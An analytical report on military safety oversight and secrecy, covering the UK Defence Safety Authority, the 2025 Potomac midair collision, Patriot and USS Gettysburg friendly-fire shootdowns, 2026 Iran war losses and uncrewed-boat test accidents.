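The defence secretary has promised the Defence Safety Authority operational independence in its charter. But a serving officer leads it, its staff work for the ministry, and it both regulates the armed forces and investigates their accidents. American civil aviation divides those jobs between the FAA and the NTSB, so that investigators can criticize the regulator. A British accident panel that blamed lax regulation would be criticizing another part of its own organization. The civilian Health and Safety Executive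 can formally censure the ministry but cannot prosecute it.

The authority has nevertheless used its powers. In the year to March 2026, its aviation regulator stopped all crewed flying at one unit. Its public reports are blunt about senior people, noting that no more than two of the four-star service chiefs attended any one meeting of the main safety committee in the year to March 2024. Haddon-Cave had also worked in the ministry's offices, with some seconded staff and no statutory powers, yet he named people. But he was an outsider with a single task and did not need another posting from the ministry.

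Getting the ministry to respond to the safety authority's reports has been harder. The report for the year to March 2023 took nearly 12 months to reach the Defence Board, the ministry's senior management body, because of delays outside the authority. The board's members did not discuss it at a meeting, and only one, a non-executive director, sent a comment. In 2026 the authority again saw little collective action on its previous report. The authority can say that something is unsafe and sometimes stop it, but it depends on the ministry for money, repairs and publication.

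The gap between the end of the reporting period and the publication of the annual report fell from about a year in 2025 to five months in 2026. Accident inquiries still take much longer. At the end of March 2026, inquiries into a fatal Spitfire crash in May 2024 and a fatal helicopter accident in September 2024 were still open.

Some information is never published. The authority puts details of submarine safety in classified annexes and assesses the Defence Nuclear Organisation in a secret report. This is easier to justify than ending all publication by the nuclear regulator. The authority's 2026 report lists an inquiry into a machine-gun injury and several near-misses as published, but the link leads to the ministry's internal network. The summary refers to the gun's high average rate of fire and a number of contributing factors, but does not explain why the public cannot read the rest.

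Publishing may carry a military risk, since an enemy who read that Watchkeepers had trouble with cold and bad weather might have chosen to move on cold, cloudy days. There is no public evidence that anyone did, though the drone saw too little combat for this to prove much. The ministry could reduce the risk by withholding sensor limits or exact icing conditions, and the inquiry papers already omit the names of panel members. It is much harder to see how knowing in February 2017 that a drone had fallen into the sea would have helped an enemy. The benefit of publishing is clearer. An investigator whom the Army and the manufacturer could not easily dismiss told Parliament and the public that the Army's "all-weather" drone could not handle all weather.

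## The 2025 midair collision over Washington

On January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. Radar had already recorded thousands of close encounters between helicopters and airliners there, and most of the warning data was civil and unclassified. The American civil regulator was still slow to fix the hazard, as Britain's defence ministry was with hazards that its own inspectors had reported.

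The helicopter's pilots were flying an annual evaluation at night with night vision goggles. They were following Route 4, a charted helicopter route along the river's east bank with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. The jet was approaching runway 1 when the controller asked its crew to switch to runway 33, whose approach path crosses Route 4. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a helicopter at 200 feet over the shoreline would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal glidepath to runway 33, and closer if it strayed over the water.

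The controller told the helicopter crew about the jet, but because of poor radio reception they missed the word "circling", which meant that the jet was changing runways. The instructor pilot said he had the jet in sight, though he was probably looking at a different aircraft. He got permission to keep clear of the jet by eye, which controllers call visual separation. Twenty seconds before the collision, the controller told the crew to pass behind the jet, but one of the pilots pressed a microphone switch at that moment and blocked the instruction. The aircraft collided at 278 feet. The helicopter's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low, an error within the permitted tolerances, so the crew thought they were below their altitude limit.

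### Counting the close encounters

The FAA and the airlines pool safety data through a program called ASIAS, and a contractor analyzes the data for them. After the crash, ASIAS and the FAA searched their records for encounters near the airport, and the Army searched its own.

| What the records show | Period | Number | Who held the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner and helicopter less than 1 nautical mile apart horizontally and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 | FAA, ASIAS |
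| The same, less than 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 | FAA, ASIAS |
| Airplane within 1,000 feet of a helicopter on Route 1 or 4 | January 2018 to February 2025 | 4,067 | FAA |
| The same, within 500 feet | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 | FAA |
| Airline pilots' confidential reports of close calls with helicopters | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 | Airlines, ASIAS |
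| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | 0 | Army |

The well-known figure of 15,214 is the least alarming of the radar counts. It equals 1.6 percent of the airport's commercial flights in that period, and many of the pilots may have been keeping a safe distance by eye. The encounters within 500 feet are more worrying. CBS News' *Near-daily warning signs about helicopters preceded D.C. midair collision, FAA data shows* counted 99 of them in 2024, nearly two a week.

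When NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy announced the larger figure in March 2025, she said the data came from a voluntary safety reporting system, according to FlightGlobal. The NTSB later explained that the counts came from radar, so they did not depend on anyone admitting a mistake. Radar recorded about 67 encounters a year within 500 feet on the two routes, while airline pilots filed about 18 reports a year. Even if every report described a different one of those encounters, pilots would have reported only about one in four.

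### Why the Army had no reports

The helicopter belonged to the 12th Aviation Battalion, the only Army unit that routinely flies around Washington. In the year before the crash, the battalion sent its brigade's safety manager five near-miss reports. Three were about wildlife strikes, one was about covers left open on the ground, and one was about an off-duty event. A company safety officer told investigators he'd had "a pretty easy job".

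Fear of punishment does not seem to explain the lack of near-miss reports. The NTSB found that the battalion's soldiers felt comfortable raising concerns with safety officers and commanders, and usually did so in conversation. They could also file reports anonymously, though without the promise of immunity that airline pilots get. None of the pilots gave a reason for not using the reporting system.

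Many helicopter crews may not have known that they had come close to an airliner. When a helicopter without collision-avoidance equipment sets off an alert in a jet, only the jet's crew receive it, and the FAA had no procedure for telling the helicopter's operator. Most of the Army pilots investigators interviewed also wrongly believed that staying below the route's maximum altitude kept them clear of airliners. A pilot who believes this has no reason to report a jet passing overhead. Tinsley's warning that people overlook near-misses for ordinary psychological reasons fits this battalion better than Sagan's emphasis on blame.

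Recorded flight data could have made up for the missing reports. Pentagon rules required programs for flight-data monitoring, protected reporting like the airlines', and cockpit observation, but the brigade had none of them. An Army official testified that the monitoring program was an unfunded requirement and that the Office of the Secretary of Defense had turned down the Army's requests for money. The Army therefore analyzed Black Hawk flight data only for maintenance. FAA radar data from January 2024 to January 2025 later showed that 260 of the 523 helicopter flights through the northern part of Route 4, where the collision happened, had exceeded the altitude limit at least once.

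The Army also gave its safety officers too many other jobs. The battalion's safety officer spent about three-quarters of his time on workplace safety, and his latest talk to aircrews had covered winter hazards, including slips and falls. Homendy told Congress there was "a disconnect", according to CBS News. Yet in November 2024 Army inspectors had rated the battalion's safety management 94 percent compliant. The NTSB had no information on how the inspectors reached that score.

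### Data that nobody shared or examined

The FAA had most of the evidence, but the aircraft operators saw little of it. PSA, the airline that flew the jet for American, had no access to the FAA's radar-based counts. PSA required its pilots to report every instruction to climb or descend from their collision-avoidance system. But the system stops issuing those instructions when a descending jet is below 900 feet, and jets approaching runway 33 are below that height when they cross Route 4. PSA had therefore not identified a heightened risk of hitting a helicopter.

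The Army did not belong to ASIAS, did not ask the FAA for data and did not routinely read what the FAA published. The controllers' union had agreements with 35 airlines to compare confidential reports but none with a military operator, although the Air Force's transport command has arranged to share reports with the FAA's program for controllers. Sharing would probably have helped, since one helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had been triggering alerts in airliners.

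The FAA also failed to examine much of its own data. Between June 2022 and May 2025, its software flagged 874 encounters around the airport for review, and the reviewers classified none as a near midair collision. The NTSB found that they had mostly checked for rule violations, but under visual separation two aircraft can pass dangerously close without violating a rule. The FAA had used another radar system mainly to study the efficiency of air traffic, and counted the 348 encounters within 500 feet only after the crash.

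National comparisons did not reveal the problem either. The FAA's analyses combined all the traffic at each airport, which obscured the risk from helicopters. One common measure, how often collision-avoidance systems told crews to climb or descend, left out the lowest part of each approach, where jets were closest to the helicopter routes. Its results would have been reassuring, with 13.9 such instructions per 10,000 flights near Reagan National compared with 21.7 nationally. The airport ranked 114th of 257.

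### Warnings that reached the regulator

A military helicopter and a regional jet had nearly collided in the same area in 2013. Controllers in the airport's tower formed a working group and proposed moving this part of Route 4 east, over a highway. Members told the NTSB that they had raised the idea again later but could not recall getting a formal answer. One remembered hearing that the route had to stay "due to continuity of government operations or security".

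This is the clearest sign that secrecy may have prevented a fix, but the evidence is weak. The NTSB could not obtain any document recording the requests or the replies, so it is unknown who cited security or whether anyone questioned it. About six weeks after the crash, the FAA removed this part of the route from its charts, which suggests the government's need for it had not been absolute.

In 2022 the working group also proposed warning pilots by marking three hotspots on the helicopter chart, including one where the aircraft later collided. The FAA's charting office refused because it used the word "hotspots" only for places on the ground. The FAA also could not show that it had done the annual chart reviews its own rules required.

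A former safety specialist at the tower said managers had discouraged reports because they made the facility "look bad", and that she had faced retaliation for raising problems. But controllers told investigators they felt comfortable filing confidential reports. Both accounts could be true, since a controller can file a confidential report without confronting a manager. The tower's managers had some of the motives Sagan attributes to military commanders, although they worked for a civilian agency and their data was unclassified.

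Outsiders could read some of the warnings too. In April 2024 an airline pilot reported to NASA's public database that a helicopter had passed about 300 feet below the jet, and asked for better separation along the river. NPR's *FAA data shows 30 near misses at Reagan airport* (2025), published the day after the crash, counted the near midair collisions reported there since 1987. At least ten of the 30 involved military aircraft. The public part of the FAA database ended in March 2021, so anyone could have done most of this count years earlier, but few outsiders had a reason to look before the crash.

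### Flying without broadcasting a position

Aircraft in busy American airspace must normally broadcast their position through a system called ADS-B Out. Other aircraft can display that position if they carry a receiver, known as ADS-B In. The public can also receive the broadcasts, and websites show the tracks. The armed forces do not want to reveal the routes and landing sites of sensitive missions, so federal rules allow those flights not to broadcast.

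In its procedures, the Army brigade interpreted "sensitive" broadly to include training flights to mission sites or along mission routes, so the evaluation flight qualified. The FAA had received no ADS-B data from this helicopter for two years.

The helicopter could not have broadcast its position because its transponder had been set up incorrectly. About eight minutes before the collision, its crew apparently selected a mode that should have started the broadcast, although Army procedures prohibited changing modes in flight. The NTSB thinks they probably wanted to be visible near the airport. The Army had no recurring transponder inspection that would have caught the fault. Because the unit's helicopters often flew without broadcasting, a missing signal was unlikely to make anyone suspicious, so this secrecy practice probably helped hide the fault from the Army itself.

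It also protected less than it seemed to, because once the crew changed modes, ground stations could work out the helicopter's position from the arrival times of its other transponder signals, and its track appeared in public databases.

The missing broadcast mattered less in this crash than the political argument might suggest. The NTSB concluded that it did not contribute, because controllers could see the helicopter on radar and the jet had no ADS-B In to receive one. The jet's older system announced "Traffic, traffic" about 19 seconds before impact but did not indicate where to look. In a simulation, an ADS-B In system gave the crew a spoken warning with the helicopter's position 59 seconds before impact. Homendy has said that receivers in both aircraft would have prevented the collision, according to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026).

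Receivers work best when every aircraft broadcasts, and silent aircraft are harder to identify after a near-miss. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory studied 366 collision-avoidance instructions that airliners received near the airport between April 2023 and March 2025, and could confidently identify the other aircraft in only 123 cases. In 56 of these, the other aircraft was a helicopter, nearly always owned by a police or medical operator. Yet about 79 percent of helicopter flights on the routes near the airport were military. Military helicopters may be among the unidentified aircraft, or they may have flown where the airliners' systems no longer gave instructions. The Army cannot learn which explanation is right without better identification.

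### Changes since the crash

The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, and the House passed a competing bill, the ALERT Act, in April 2026. Negotiators settled the civilian provisions in November but needed longer for the military ones. On December 7, 2026, congressional leaders announced a final agreement that they expected to include in a year-end package. Congress had not yet voted on it.

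Under the agreement, routine flights, proficiency flights and flights carrying other federal officials would lose the exemption from broadcasting, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026). An annual evaluation like the Black Hawk's would apparently no longer qualify. The FAA would have a year to change its regulations. GAO would compare how often agencies used the exemption before and after the change, and the Transportation Department's inspector general would audit the FAA's oversight. These checks seem well suited to a secret activity, because auditors can report the number of non-broadcasting flights without revealing where they went.

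In *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, Walsh (2026) reports that under the deal, special missions would keep an exception and a new office would coordinate between the FAA and the Defense Department. The office could help them exchange near-miss data, but the NTSB made a more specific request, that the FAA notify everyone involved soon after a near collision and publish a database of close encounters based on one objective definition.

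The Army had made smaller changes by January 2026. It ordered transponder checks, and its reporting system now sends every near-miss report to the unit's safety officer, who must respond. The reporting change should help people who already file reports, but it will not detect encounters that crews never noticed. The NTSB also recommended flight-data monitoring for Army helicopters, a survey of why pilots don't report, and flight-safety staff with their own funding. The Army's existing deadline for a complete safety management system is the end of 2030, and the congressional agreement would not require aircraft to have ADS-B In until the end of 2031.

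## Air defence systems that fired on friendly aircraft

Air defence crews cannot discuss their systems' faults in public as freely as anyone could discuss the helicopter routes near Reagan National, because the details could help an enemy. If a crew reports that its computer misclassifies certain descending aircraft as missiles, an enemy who reads the report learns how to make the crew waste a shot, or how to get past without being fired on.

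The best-documented cases come from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three crew members. An American F-16 also attacked a Patriot battery.

### How Patriot classified its targets

Patriot's computers classify each object the radar detects, partly from how it flies. Operators see these classifications as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The system also sends aircraft a coded identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted version called Mode 1 and an encrypted one called Mode 4.

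Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorizes it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, argues that a mostly automatic system made sense for Safeguard, but that Patriot works lower down, where there are many more objects it could confuse with one another.

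Patriot batteries in Iraq were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles and some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft in 30 days.

Friendly flights so outnumbered missiles that even a very accurate classifier would produce a high share of false alarms. If Patriot mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles along with the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would be wrong. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war were against friendly aircraft.

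### Three incidents in 2003

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, a Tornado returning from Iraq was descending toward an air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the RAF's inquiry, reports that a Patriot crew on the ground saw a symbol on their screen indicating an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The computer's criteria for identifying such missiles covered the many available worldwide, not just those Iraq might have, and were broad enough to include a descending Tornado. The battery sent an IFF challenge and got no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire on the apparent missile, and fired.

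The Tornado's IFF had failed, most likely because it lost power, and the cockpit may have shown no warning. The battery could challenge aircraft in Mode 4 but had no Mode 1 codes loaded. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. But if it had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them, and the Army had trained them to engage early and trust the system. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement.

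In the F-16 incident, the Patriot battery was the target. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that a battery mistakenly tracked the fighter, which attacked a radar in response. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site. Nobody was hurt, according to the U.S. Army (2004). The Defense Science Board's public summary covers the incident in one sentence, which omits how the battery had classified the F-16, whether it was in automatic mode and what its crew could see.

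After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a further check before a battery fired. Hawley explains that they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On April 2, radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He only meant to prepare them, but he had forgotten or did not know that his batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired.

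The interceptor was a type that uses its own seeker to find its target in the last part of its flight. There was no ballistic missile to find, and it hit a nearby F/A-18 whose pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew they had hit an aircraft.

Commanders had introduced the standby rule within eleven days of the first accident, in response to it. The rule added a safeguard, but it also turned an order to get ready into an order to fire. Perrow warned that repairs could create unforeseen interactions like this one, and Hawley calls such incidents normal accidents in Perrow's sense.

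Some outsiders suggested a simpler safeguard, a rule against firing at airplanes, but it would not have saved either aircraft because the system had identified each one as a missile. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that there was no reason ever to fire at an airplane because Iraq's air force was grounded.

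The Air Force then took away the batteries' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. This prevented another shootdown, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask first. In Hawley's view, the order took Patriot out of the war, and the coalition was lucky that Iraq fired no more missiles at it.

### The warnings before the war

The Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4 had already performed poorly in many exercises, and that the Board "remains puzzled" why nobody had found the resolve to fix the problem properly. One likely reason is that a missed reply in an exercise kills nobody. Another is that IFF needs working equipment in every aircraft and every battery, and these belong to different services and countries, so no single office bears the consequences of a failure.

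The misclassifications had precedents too. Hawley reports anecdotes of close calls in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot's automatic mode misidentified friendly aircraft as threats, and says that some similar incidents occurred later in operational tests. He gives no number for either.

These errors must have been fairly common to appear in tests at all. Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 coalition flights in 2003. At that rate, a test with 1,000 friendly flights would have a chance of only

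1 − e^(−1,000/20,500) ≈ 5%

of producing even one. Misclassifications that stopped short of a shootdown, or would have done so with live missiles, were probably much more frequent, and the Army could have counted them.

When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode, partly because early studies, including Hawley's, had found that the software handled ambiguous situations badly. The Army later accepted the mode because crews could not engage ballistic missiles fast enough by hand. After the Gulf War, it regarded the automatic mode as a success, then gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their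 skill at tracking everything else in the air.

In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning that the Army was heading for trouble. He raised his concerns with the people who designed the system and its training, but he "got nowhere". His project ended that year, and the paper was not published until 2005. After the shootdowns, he gave it to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry, and one of the inquiry's technical specialists told Hawley that it had predicted everything that happened.

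Hawley's account deserves some caution because he is describing his own foresight, but the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board independently found that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. Hawley also offers a plausible reason why tests changed so little. The Pentagon usually sets a system's requirements first and tests it with real crews near the end, when a misclassification is an obstacle to meeting a deadline and there is rarely time or money for a redesign. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) also treats the Patriot shootdowns as a software problem, and compares them with three other cases, including the 1988 shootdown of an Iranian airliner by the cruiser USS Vincennes.

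A civilian apparently prevented a Patriot launch in one near-miss during the war. The Register (2004) quotes a witness who recalled a technical representative from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, bursting through the door and shouting "Don't shoot!" Neither the British summary nor the Defense Science Board's mentions this.

### What stayed classified

The Defense Science Board classified its full report and published a summary with about three pages of findings. The summary describes the faults in general terms, such as poor IFF and weak communication links, and gives no failure rates. Its list of briefings includes one by the National Security Agency on the security of Mode 4 and another on a "ban on data in and out of theater". The second title suggests that rules about moving information may have made it harder to identify aircraft, but the summary does not discuss this possibility.

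The investigators seem to have had access to the evidence despite classification. The task force heard from the Army's program office, the Air Force's investigators, CENTCOM and Raytheon. The RAF's board had American witness statements, and it credited the US Army's cooperation for the accuracy of its findings. It recommended that both American investigating boards get its full report and that British liaison officers check what the Americans did with their own findings. Before the war, the bigger obstacle was that people who knew about the faults could not get anyone to pay for repairs or change the training.

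Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge the fixes. The Army announced changes to hardware, software and tactics in 2004 but, understandably, gave few details. Hawley's 2017 account is more detailed. He says the Army added checks before a battery fires, taught trainees to question the system's classifications, and included incidents like those of 2003 in their courses. But it did not lengthen training much, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became expert. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events did not follow the script.

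The Defense Science Board's remedy was to give operators more control over Patriot, but Hawley doubts that people can watch an automated system for hours and then reliably correct it within a minute. He argues that a system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, even if the rules require human control. He still accepts that a crew facing a large missile attack needs the automatic mode. Giving operators a veto will therefore help only if they have the time, training and information to use it.

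### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The next well-documented case supports Hawley's doubts, because a human commander decided to fire. Early on December 22, 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had just attacked the ships with drones and missiles, and the Gettysburg's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile.

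The two people in the first jet ejected before the missile hit it. The pilot of the second used the afterburners and kept a hand ready to eject, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship had also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it. Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us," but the battle watch captain had still not ordered a ceasefire almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

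The Gettysburg had the latest version of Aegis, the Navy's system for tracking aircraft and controlling a ship's weapons, according to the American Homefront Project (2025). But the equipment that fed it information had been failing for weeks. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, went down for about three hours that evening. The identification friend or foe (IFF) system failed intermittently in several ways. The sailors on watch did not know that IFF was not working. Investigators found that an "expectation and false belief" that both systems worked contributed to the shootdown.

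The crew also had poor information about what was in the air. They thought all the friendly aircraft had landed. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter was landing, and the radar plane overhead had problems too. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the rest of its group.

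On the Gettysburg, people had noticed the faults but had not told the sailors who were relying on the equipment, whereas the Tornado's crew probably had no way of knowing that their IFF had failed. A note at the start of each watch listing what was broken would have taken little effort and might have prevented the shootdown.

The Navy also found that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet. More than 30 of its warships had fought in the area by then. A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had since spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, and another described 15 new training initiatives. The Navy has not said how many other crews had noticed the IFF fault before the shootdown, or whether anyone had compared their reports. If several had noticed it, an office that collected their reports could have warned the Gettysburg.

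### Who answered for it

The Navy released its 152-page investigation in December 2025, nearly a year after the shootdown. It concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "neither responsible nor prudent", but also that action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. The Navy had removed the captain in January. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the total risk the group was carrying. Senior officers do not usually accept blame in published investigations, and his admission makes it harder to treat the shootdown as one captain's mistake.

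After the F/A-18's loss in 2003, an Army board had recommended a reprimand for someone more junior, the tactical director, on the grounds that he had enough evidence to stop the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought the board was judging with hindsight, since the director had done what the Army taught him. The case against the Gettysburg's captain seems stronger, because investigators found that he could have understood and reduced the problems with his equipment and crew. But both decisions could make other crews reluctant to report a track they had almost fired on.

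The Navy redacted names, punishments and many of the report's conclusions. A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had disciplined people but that he did not "feel an obligation to publish those results to the world". In its press release, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy blamed too little joint training, crew members who did not challenge the decision forcefully enough, and poor cohesion. The release did not mention the broken equipment, which was the fault most likely to exist on another ship.

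Silence during the year also did harm. Accounts that the aircrew had shared with squadron mates ended up on social media. Investigators found that the aircrew were upset because nobody seemed to be preventing a recurrence or holding anyone accountable. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Admiral Jim Kilby, the vice chief of naval operations, had promised in January that the Navy would learn from the shootdown. Work on the software may well have been under way by then, but the people who had nearly died did not see it. The Navy could have told them privately what had changed without revealing anything to the Houthis.

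### Friendly fire in the 2026 Iran war

Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait on the morning of March 2, 2026, local time, soon after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake during an Iranian attack and that the cause was under investigation.

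People have since disagreed about what fired on the jets. The *Wall Street Journal*, citing anonymous sources, reported that it was a Kuwaiti F/A-18. The War Zone thought this fitted the damage to one of the jets but could not confirm it, and Janes called it uncorroborated. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* said the general consensus pointed to a Kuwaiti Patriot. By May, Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged in Operation Epic* (2026) was stating as fact that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired. The October update of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still attributed the losses to friendly fire without identifying what fired, citing CENTCOM's March statement.

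On December 4, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. CENTCOM's preliminary assessment blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). An American official told the Associated Press anonymously that US forces had fired on the jet (Abraham, 2026, *Iran war*). CENTCOM has not said which aircraft was responsible, why it targeted the F-16 or whether a weapon hit the jet.

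These four apparent friendly-fire losses have no published explanation, so it would be premature to blame automation for any of them. The Congressional Research Service, which advises lawmakers, lists 81 American aircraft lost or damaged in the war, more than half of them drones. It compiled the list from news reports and official statements, and it warns that classification may change the count. A fighter crash is hard to hide, but such a list would not include aircraft that were targeted but not hit.

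The Pentagon also announced that it would stop using the term "friendly fire" and call these events "incorrect targeting". According to Frank (2026), in *Pentagon Drops Term ‘Friendly Fire’ After US Fighter Jet Goes Down*, the new term covers any engagement of American or allied forces by friendly units. The change may make near-misses easier to include, because a unit can target an aircraft incorrectly without hitting it. But analysts will have to search for both terms to compare new incidents with those of 2003 and 2024.

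### Fault reports an enemy could use

The Tornado case shows how an enemy can exploit a fault report. To repair the system, engineers needed to know which speeds, heights and angles of descent made the computer classify a target as an anti-radiation missile. An enemy with the same figures could fly cheap drones on that path to make a battery use up its interceptors, or design a missile to stay outside the criteria. Narrowing the criteria protects friendly aircraft but makes the exact limits more valuable to an enemy.

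Remedies can be just as revealing. If Iraq had known that Patriot batteries needed the Air Force's permission to fire, it would have had a reason to use missiles with the shortest flight times. An enemy who knows that a ship's IFF is unreliable can expect its crew to hesitate, and might attack while friendly aircraft are landing. Designers of civil aircraft don't have this problem, because physical hazards such as gravity don't change in response to published safety information.

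A force can tell all its crews, including those who operate other systems, about much of what went wrong in these cases without revealing secret figures or how a radar works. The Army had taught crews to trust a target's classification without looking for contrary evidence. An order to prepare had become an order to fire. Sailors did not know that their IFF was broken.

Pilots can also get instructions without the reasons for them. After the Tornado's loss, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that crews get a cockpit warning if their IFF fails. Both measures would help a pilot who knows nothing about Patriot's criteria. But people tend to skip procedures when they don't know what the procedures prevent.

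The British summary is a good example of what a government can publish. It appeared 14 months after the accident and stated that the criteria were too broad, that the crew had about a minute, that the battery lacked Mode 1 codes and that the Tornado's IFF had failed. It left out the figures an enemy would need to imitate a missile. An attacker could still guess from it that Patriot crews would fire quickly at anything that seemed to be diving at them, but the ministry evidently judged that explaining two deaths was worth that risk.

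Engineers need the exact figures, and so do allies who operate the same equipment. Four coalition countries contributed 22 Patriot fire units to the 2003 war, and Kuwait also uses American air defences. Allied governments can share classified reports, as the British and Americans did in 2003, but an ally that has not yet installed the new software remains exposed if details of the old fault leak. It is therefore safest to publish details of a technical fault after every operator has repaired it, which may take years.

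Forces could share counts of misidentified friendly aircraft sooner. After an exercise or a day of combat, analysts could compare the flight records of friendly aircraft with how each battery or ship had classified them, and find errors that crews had not noticed or had not wanted to report. The figures for each system would have to stay secret, because an enemy could use them to choose which system to deceive. But a cleared auditor could tell legislators whether the total was falling and how many known faults were overdue for repair. The records would need to be better than those from 2003, which often lacked the data the Defense Science Board needed to establish exactly what had failed.

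In the Gettysburg report, the Navy disclosed that IFF had failed in several specific ways and that the software fault was fleet-wide, which an enemy could have used before the repairs. It redacted the punishments, which would have been of little use to an enemy at any time. The Navy could reasonably have withheld sailors' names for privacy and still published how many people it disciplined, at what ranks and for what kind of failure. Crews deciding whether to report their own close calls would then have had a better idea of what to expect.

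## Failures of uncrewed and autonomous systems in testing and use

After the Gettysburg shootdown, investigators could ask the sailors what they had believed and the aircrew what they had seen, but an uncrewed boat has no one aboard to interview after an accident. The US Navy tested several uncrewed boats off California in the summer of 2025, and the public learned of accidents in those tests mainly because insiders talked to reporters.

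On June 23, a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. The captain was rescued and declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* made the accident public the following week. A Navy spokesperson confirmed it and said that, according to a preliminary investigation, an "inadvertent command" had turned the engine on. The Navy had held a safety stand-down and was adding procedures. The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a malfunction. Operators of similar boats would need to know, because a switch cover prevents an accidental press but not a stray signal.

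In another test in July, two boats built by the rival companies Saronic and BlackSea collided. One stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, the other hit its side and vaulted over its deck. Reuters obtained videos and published the story on August 20. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including failed communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software. The Navy and both makers declined to comment. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had acquired technology for the tests, then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software. L3Harris said it stood behind its product's safety, and nobody has shown publicly that its software caused either accident.

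The accidents almost certainly happened, since the Navy confirmed the first and Reuters verified the videos of the second. The evidence for their causes is much weaker because it comes from one anonymous person.

In an earlier trial in May, the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when more than a dozen rejected their instructions and idled, endangering other vessels, according to The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025). Personnel worked through the night to tow them in. The boats used Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. But four sailors added a warning to the routine follow-up report, and the report also included a complaint that company representatives had misguided the military, according to Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, which cites the newspaper's story. Outsiders learned of the problem six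 months later, and only because the newspaper had seen the report.

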